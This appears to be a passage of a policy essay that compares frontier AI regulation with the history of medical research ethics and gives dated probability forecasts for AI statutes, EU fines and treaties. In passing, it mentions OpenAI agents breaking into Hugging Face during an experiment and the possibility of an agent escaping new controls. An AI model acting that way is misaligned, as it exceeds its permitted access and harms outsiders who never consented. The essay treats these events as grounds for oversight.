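On 30 November 2026, the heads of several companies called for limits within hours of each other. Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the overall pace of development. Under his speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that "the only way to ensure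 universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

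Amodei's position has hardened quickly. Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In an essay of June 2026, Amodei argued that regulation should now go beyond them, and compared AI models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He wanted frontier models to undergo technical testing, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was asking the whole industry to slow down, though he still thinks a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable.

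French drug companies, which helped push for the 1988 act that made their trials legal, are a closer medical parallel to AI companies than Beecher is. Their example shows that an industry can help produce a real law for its own reasons. AI companies also stand to gain from a law, since it could let each of them slow down without losing ground to the others.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but companies that make many small custom models cannot. This objection is strong against a law covering every model but weak against one like California's, whose main duties don't apply to small developers. Exempting small models, however, worries safety advocates, because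 people can download some of them and strip their safeguards. No threshold can satisfy both these advocates and Sacks.

Anthropic's conduct supports the charge more than Sacks's argument does. In October, a draft bill the company had circulated in Congress became public. It would have overridden some state laws and defined a catastrophic incident as one that caused at least 50 deaths. Curi notes that laws in California and elsewhere also define AI catastrophes by deaths. In medical research, though, a threshold of 50 would have excluded Ellen Roche's death at Johns Hopkins and all eleven deaths in the Kano drug trial. An Anthropic official later withdrew parts of the bill, and the company says it opposes overriding state laws unless rigorous federal rules replace them.

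Politicians in both parties distrust the AI industry. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, told Curi that it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that billionaires could not be trusted with decisions about safety. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained in a letter to Dario Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company ultimately wants to stop states from regulating. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest plan has had a chilly reception outside his company.

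This distrust may help a bill if legislators decide to write one tougher than the companies want. So far it has mainly given each side a reason to ignore the other. White found in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were still divided in September, when the major developers had already backed Amodei's call. Eleven weeks after that first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement.

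The champions of reform in medicine held powerful offices. Shannon ran the agency that paid for the research, and Senator Edward Kennedy chaired the subcommittee that could take it over. Amodei and Altman can publish essays and lobby. The nearest counterpart to Shannon is the president's Super Intelligence Force, which can draw on existing agencies. It has set deadlines for the companies but no penalty for missing them.

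### Levers over private companies

Grant conditions did the most for American research ethics, but they barely affect frontier laboratories, because private investors and customers pay for their work. Conditions on market access can replace them. The strongest match with medicine is that companies must obey the AI Act to sell a frontier model in Europe, much as they must follow the rules for trials to sell a drug. The US Commerce Department has similar power through its export controls, but only Europe has tied such power to published rules.

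Public procurement also looks promising because governments buy a great deal of AI, but a purchasing condition enforces whatever the buyer wants, and the buyer may want fewer restrictions. In the clearest American case, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees of those two companies had urged them to refuse the same uses, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. In 1961 the Army put the Nuremberg rules into its research contracts and Harvard talked it out of them, whereas in the Anthropic case the supplier wanted the limits and the military buyer objected.

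Liability is more developed. Besides the suits by the attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission has a developing investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi. As with malpractice law, liability arises only after an injury, but fear of a lawsuit helped move health officials to write the 1966 grant rule. Companies that face different suits or statutes in every state also have a reason to bargain, and could accept federal duties in exchange for Congress overriding the state laws.

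Congress and the health department made a similar bargain in 1974, but none of the three bills now offers one, because all would leave stronger state laws in place. Even if Congress were willing, the parties would have to agree on whom the law covers. CSIS found that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation.

### What earlier comparisons got right

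Scholars were comparing AI with medicine before most of these rules existed. In 2019 Mittelstadt noted that at least 84 groups had published principles for AI, and that the principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics. He thought the resemblance was misleading for four reasons:

- Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, whereas developers' first duty is to their company's shareholders.
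- AI has no long professional history from which to learn what good conduct is.
- Nobody has proven methods for turning AI principles into daily practice.
- Few legal or professional penalties apply when a developer breaks the principles.

The first two reasons still hold. The third is partly out of date, because companies now publish frameworks with risk thresholds and the EU's code of practice sets out how to assess a model, though much of the wording remains vague. The fourth is largely out of date. Mittelstadt thought stronger accountability unlikely in the near term, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act less than two years later. His prediction held for longer than that suggests, because the Commission could not fine a frontier developer until August 2026.

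He also warned that companies' promises give policymakers a reason not to legislate. The White House's reliance on the accord supports this warning, but California's statute is evidence against it.

Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann argued in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that bioethics succeeded mainly because its debates reached legislators, which is the explanation closest to what the medical record supports. They reported that 98% of the AI guidelines in a large review created no legal obligation, and that only 18.7% of those from governments proposed binding rules. They also described an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, in which the ACM's code of ethics had no detectable influence on ethical decisions. This fits Mittelstadt's view, based on the wider research, that a code changes behaviour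 only when an organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it.

Corrêa and colleagues doubted that lawmakers could do much while there were no licensed developers to whom the law could apply. Lawmakers have since applied the law to companies instead. Drug law had always worked that way, making the sponsor responsible for the trial.

Véliz drew three lessons from medicine: write codes, set up ethics committees, and respect people's autonomy. The companies have codes, and her warning that they can change them at will has proved accurate. She wanted committees whose members had secure jobs, some independence and the power to block a project. The accord's board committees partly meet this standard, since they must make sure the company fixes its problems, but their members will sit on the company's own board. Johns Hopkins had committees too, but they never discussed most new proposals.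 Véliz also thought the digital world was more political than medicine and more controlled by private business, and the fight over capture has confirmed both.

Governments at first preferred codes for AI almost automatically. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, analysed 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found great enthusiasm for ethics codes. In the same documents, governments warned that regulation could stifle innovation and that the technology was poorly understood. They hardly ever raised these concerns about codes, although vague codes suffer from the same uncertainty. The European Union has since moved beyond this preference for codes, but the American federal government largely has not.

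### Few companies, many bystanders, little time

Some differences between the fields favour binding rules for AI. Medical research was spread over thousands of projects, but only six companies signed the accord and twenty signed the Seoul commitments, so a small agency could put an evaluator in each one. Legislators have also moved faster on AI than they did on medical research.

Rivalry between countries works against binding AI law. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins AI" wins. Amodei argues more carefully, rejecting a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Medicine had only a mild form of this problem, when drug companies moved their early trials out of France. Washington would worry far more about a frontier developer that moved abroad or lost its lead to a Chinese rival. The US and China have at least begun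 to cooperate, and Amodei credits the White House with steps to establish a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

Consent is a deeper difficulty. It is the central rule of medical research, and it works because the researcher knows who is at risk and can ask them. Hugging Face's staff became part of OpenAI's experiment only when the agents broke in. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but a better one would affect nearly everyone who uses the internet, and no company could get their consent first.

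Medicine faced a smaller version of this problem when research moved from bodies to data. The Havasupai, a Native American tribe, sued Arizona State University because researchers had used members' genetic material in ways the members had not agreed to. Mittelstadt cites research showing that professionals behave worse when they are far from their potential victims, and AI developers may never learn whom their decisions hurt. For AI, the useful part of the medical model is therefore prior independent review, because a reviewer can consider people who cannot be asked for consent.

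Time may matter most. Congress took almost two years to pass a law in response to the Tuskegee story. A similar delay after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 would mean a law in the summer of 2028. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.

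Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can automate research so soon. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results, and they see a growing gap between how agents perform on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their evidence is a good reason not to treat 2027 as settled, but they too expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so it is a poor reason to plan on having as long as medicine had.

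Some legislators already doubt that they can keep up with AI. In a September document from the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories called on frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with terms that the companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. They stressed that it would not replace government action, and said they were acting because of the speed of developments. New York had already passed one of the country's few frontier AI laws, but its legislators asked for a voluntary code because they expected it to arrive sooner than another law.

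## Forecast: which frontier AI commitments will become law, and when

The six propositions below have dates because a prediction that AI will "follow the same path" as medicine would be too vague to check. Each probability starts from how often or how quickly something similar happened in medicine, but the final figure is the author's judgement. The medical samples are small, so differences of five percentage points mean very little.

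| Proposition | Deadline | Starting point in medicine | Probability (author's judgement) | Nearest published forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The European Commission fines a frontier developer under the AI Act | End of 2028 | 26% | 25% | – |
| An American, British or EU authority restricts a new model's first public release on safety grounds | End of 2028 | Routine where approval is compulsory | 45% | 25% by 2028 |
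| A US federal statute sets binding safety duties for frontier developers | End of 2028 | 23% | 35% | 13% and 32%, for 2026 alone |
| An American AI statute, federal or state, bars dangerous models or lets officials block them | End of 2028 | One of two federal acts | 25% | – |
| The Council of Europe's AI convention is in force | End of 2028 | 75% | 60% | – |
| A treaty limiting frontier training binds both the US and China | End of 2035 | Close to zero | 10% | 25% for a looser treaty |

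### A fine from Brussels

Regulators in medicine were slow to punish anyone. In the about 14 years after the 1962 drug law, American prosecutors took two investigators to court on the FDA's referral, or one every seven years. At that rate, the chance of at least one case in the 25 months to the end of 2028 is about 26% (1 − e^(−2.07/7)).

The Commission has some advantages over the FDA of the 1960s. It has only a few companies to watch, it has already sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can penalize companies without a criminal trial. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, which is easier to prove than a failure to manage risk.

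But the European Commission works slowly. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company in December 2025. At that pace, an AI Act case opened this month would finish only weeks before the forecast period ends. OpenAI and Anthropic can also argue that the Act exempts research before release. These considerations roughly cancel out, which leaves the estimate at 25%.

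### An order to hold back a model

The FDA could keep thalidomide off the American market because companies needed its permission to sell a drug. Regulators routinely refuse or delay approval when it is compulsory, but otherwise they mostly act after the harm. Regulation of frontier AI in the United States is somewhere between the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the best published estimate. The median forecast from its panel of AI experts was a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but the institute did not count this because the models were already on sale.

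The panel's estimate now looks low, because the experts were guessing whether a government would ever do such a thing, and Washington has since come very close. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 came closer still, though the government requested it rather than ordering it. The main reason to keep the forecast below 50% is that officials who can get a delay by asking don't need an order, which the company could challenge in court. Some panelists similarly argued that voluntary restraint by companies substitutes for state action.

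### A federal statute

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* gives a usable definition of "AI regulation" for forecasting. A law counts only if it names AI explicitly and creates binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards or a compliance system with enforcement authority. Executive orders, study committees and research money don't count. The initiative's forecasters gave such a law a 1% chance of passing before 2026, and none passed.

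Bettors were more hopeful about 2026. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*, reported that traders on Polymarket put the chance of a federal AI safety bill becoming law by the end of the year at 13% on 30 May. Only about $99,000 had been traded in that market, so the price is weak evidence. A rival contract, listed in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, stood at 32% in March, but its terms were much looser, and a law that merely barred chatbots from dealing with customers would have met them. With less than four weeks of the year left, none of the frontier AI bills is law.

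Congress has about 2.4 years until the deadline, counting from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Of the thirteen medical scandals with a known outcome, three led to a statute that quickly (thalidomide, Tuskegee and the gene-edited babies), so the starting estimate is 23%.

Two things justify a higher figure: legislators and industry already have drafts, and legislators can write quickly when they want to. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reports that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, and that four other members from both parties joined its two sponsors. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision.

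The elections also helped. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) argue in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though it won't end the patchwork of state laws. The new Congress sits until January 2029, so a bill introduced early next year would not lapse before the deadline.

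However, President Trump can veto any bill until he leaves office on 20 January 2029, and he prefers that companies police themselves. The fight over state laws is nearly as serious an obstacle. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act was called the Great American AI Act. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but argued that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Companies want that override more than anything else in a federal bill, and the incoming majority has less reason to grant it.

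*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a RAND report, is more pessimistic, describing the likelihood of comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risks in the next five to ten years as low. The proposition here sets a lower bar, since a federal copy of California's statute would satisfy it. The estimate is 35% because of that lower bar and the existing bills.

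If a federal statute passes, it will almost certainly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California does. It will probably also require incident reports and independent audits.

The Seoul promise not to release a model whose risks stay too high is much less likely to become law. Congress faced a comparable choice twice in medicine. In 1962 it let officials stop a drug study before it began, but in 1974 it declined to create an independent board with authority over experiments on people. All three current bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but New York dropped a similar rule from its act. A 35% chance of a federal statute and even odds that it keeps this power give a probability of about 17%. A one-in-ten chance that some state acts alone raises the total to roughly 25%.

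### The AI convention, worked in full

The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have joined the AI treaty, which needs three more ratifications, at least two of them from Council of Europe member states. According to the Council of Europe, it will then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. To be in force by the end of 2028, it must have its fifth ratification by 31 August 2028, just under 21 months from now.

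The simplest forecast extends the present rate, but the answer depends on when the count starts.

| Way of counting | Pace | Fifth ratification | In force | Chance of three more by 31 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ratifications, since the treaty opened in September 2024 | One per 13.5 months | April 2030 | August 2030 | 20% |
| Both ratifications, since the first in May 2026 | One per 3.4 months | October 2027 | February 2028 | 95% |
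| Bosnia's only, since the first in May 2026 | One per 6.7 months | August 2028 | December 2028 | 60% |

The last column treats ratifications as independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If *m* is the number expected before the deadline, the chance of at least three is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2). Counting from the opening gives an *m* of about 1.55 and a chance of 20%.

Counting from the opening is too pessimistic because it includes the time governments always need to prepare before anyone ratifies. The second method is too optimistic because it uses the EU's ratification both as the starting date and as part of the pace. The third method avoids both mistakes, but it infers a pace from a single event, and its forecast falls in the last possible month.

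A comparison with the Oviedo Convention is less encouraging. Oviedo had four ratifications at the same age, in July 1999, and five weeks later Denmark became the fifth state to ratify. According to the Council of Europe's chart, 21 states signed Oviedo on the first day. The AI convention took 21 months to reach that number.

The bigger difference between the two treaties is who can ratify them. Four of Oviedo's first five parties (Slovakia, Greece, Slovenia and Denmark) belong to the EU today, as do 17 of its 31 parties. For the AI convention, the European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU join as a single party, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists no EU member state that has signed separately. One EU ratification would therefore replace separate ratifications by 27 countries, including the four that helped bring Oviedo into force.

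That leaves 14 other European signatories. Their record with Oviedo is a fair guide to how fast they work.

| What they did with Oviedo | Countries |
|---|---|
| Ratified within about 18 months of signing | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Georgia, San Marino |
| Ratified five to twelve years after signing | Iceland, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Switzerland |
| Never ratified | Liechtenstein, Ukraine, United Kingdom |

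The five countries that ratified the Oviedo Convention quickly are the best candidates to ratify the AI convention. But Andorra, Georgia and San Marino signed the AI convention on its first day and have already gone longer without ratifying it than they did with Oviedo. Armenia signed in January 2026 and will ratify around June 2027 if it repeats its Oviedo pace. Albania signed only this June.

Bosnia is the more hopeful example. Its Council of Ministers (2025) endorsed joining and asked for the ratification papers to be ready once the country had signed. Bosnia signed that December and ratified ten and a half months later, compared with 17 months for the Oviedo Convention. A small state that wants to join can evidently do so in about a year.

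Switzerland has also decided to ratify, but the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) schedules consultation on the necessary law for spring 2027, and parliament can take up the bill only after that. Ratification by August 2028 would be surprising. Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States have signed too, but together they can supply only one of the three missing ratifications.

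Three of the four treaties with a known date of entry into force took less than 4.3 years to reach it, and the AI convention will be 4.3 years old at the end of 2028. That gives a starting estimate of 75% that the convention will be in force by then. The smaller pool of countries lowers the estimate and Bosnia's speed raises it slightly, so 60% seems about right.

### Washington and Beijing

No treaty specific to medical research binds both the United States and China. Neither has joined the Oviedo Convention, and an attempt at a worldwide ban on cloning babies failed even though almost nobody wanted to clone them. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits medical experiments without consent, but has not ratified it. The Geneva Conventions bind both countries, but neither gave up a technology it wanted by accepting them. The record is better outside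 medicine, where both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

In *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that both countries would be party by 2035 to a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. The forecast later fell to 25%. A related question, which required only signatures, stood at 40%.

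Narrower questions have much lower forecasts. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the US and China would sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030, and a 9% chance that they would reach any agreement to limit frontier development before 2029. A treaty that only monitored AI would satisfy the 25% question but not the proposition here, which requires limits on training.

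*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving today's AI applications available. Drafts mattered a great deal in medicine, but officials or legislators had those drafts in hand. This one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

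The two governments would also have to agree on when the limits end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed existing agreements and found it unclear what conditions should lead the parties to relax the limits. A party can leave Oviedo on three months' notice, which does little harm to the others because a lapse in one country's consent law does not endanger patients elsewhere. A country that left a training treaty on the same terms could use its head start against the rest, so both sides would want strict exit rules before signing, which take time to negotiate.

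AI could change a lot in nine years, though, and both governments may be far more frightened of it in 2032 than they are now. That possibility accounts for most of the 10%.

### The likeliest order

Market-access rules come first and already exist in Europe. Statutes come next, with US states acting before Congress, and the first federal duty will probably be to publish and follow a safety framework. A treaty restricting what the leading developers may build will come last, if it comes at all.

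In France and Denmark, statutes on research preceded ratification of the Oviedo Convention. AI law may reverse that order, since the AI convention is more likely to enter into force by the end of 2028 than Congress is to pass a law. The reversal would be only formal, because the EU wrote its AI Act before it ratified the convention and will carry out the convention through the Act.

The main reason to expect binding law sooner is that events could prompt it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and even odds that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2035. Together these imply roughly a 30% chance by 2035. The panel most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and either would have identifiable victims, unlike the Hugging Face break-in. Officials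 have also changed their minds before. The White House had mostly tried to block state safety laws, but Bullock describes a remarkable shift in Washington after Anthropic announced Mythos and its cyber capabilities in April 2026.

The slower course does not require a dramatic event. The accord's companies could meet their deadlines, the president could keep pointing to the accord, and Congress could spend two years arguing over state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that Congress had introduced many AI bills but advanced few of them. Market losses could also make Congress more cautious. Klaassen and colleagues report that investors sold $2.5 trillion of technology shares in the days after the midterms, and some legislators will not want to be blamed for a second fall. In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic could persuade the Commission that their tests were exempt research, which would delay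 the first fine until another case.

The slower course is somewhat likelier through 2028, and a single bad accident could overturn that.

### Signs to watch

A court ruling on state AI laws would affect the chances of a federal law, but it is hard to predict in which direction. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* forecast that Trump would issue an order against state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued the order in December 2025, and the second prediction is unresolved. If the courts protect state laws, companies will have more reason to accept federal duties in exchange for a single set of rules. If the courts strike those laws down, companies could lose interest in a federal bill, or Congress could hurry to fill the gap.

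The other signs are easier to read. The revised probabilities are also the author's judgement, and each assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Sign | Proposition affected | Probability now | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens a formal investigation by March 2027 | Fine under the AI Act | 25% | 35% |
| No formal investigation by the end of 2027 | Fine under the AI Act | 25% | 5% |
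| A company misses the accord's 31 December deadline without consequences, or an agent escapes under the new controls | Federal statute | 35% | 45% |
| A committee in either chamber approves a frontier bill with Republican votes by the end of 2027 | Federal statute | 35% | 55% |
| No committee vote by the end of 2027 | Federal statute | 35% | 15% |
| Washington publishes written criteria for its early-access reviews | Order restricting a release | 45% | 55% |
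| A third state ratifies the AI convention by June 2027 | Convention in force | 60% | 75% |
| No further ratification by the end of 2027 | Convention in force | 60% | 10% |
| The US and China agree on a way to verify how much computing power each uses for training | Training treaty | 10% | 30% |
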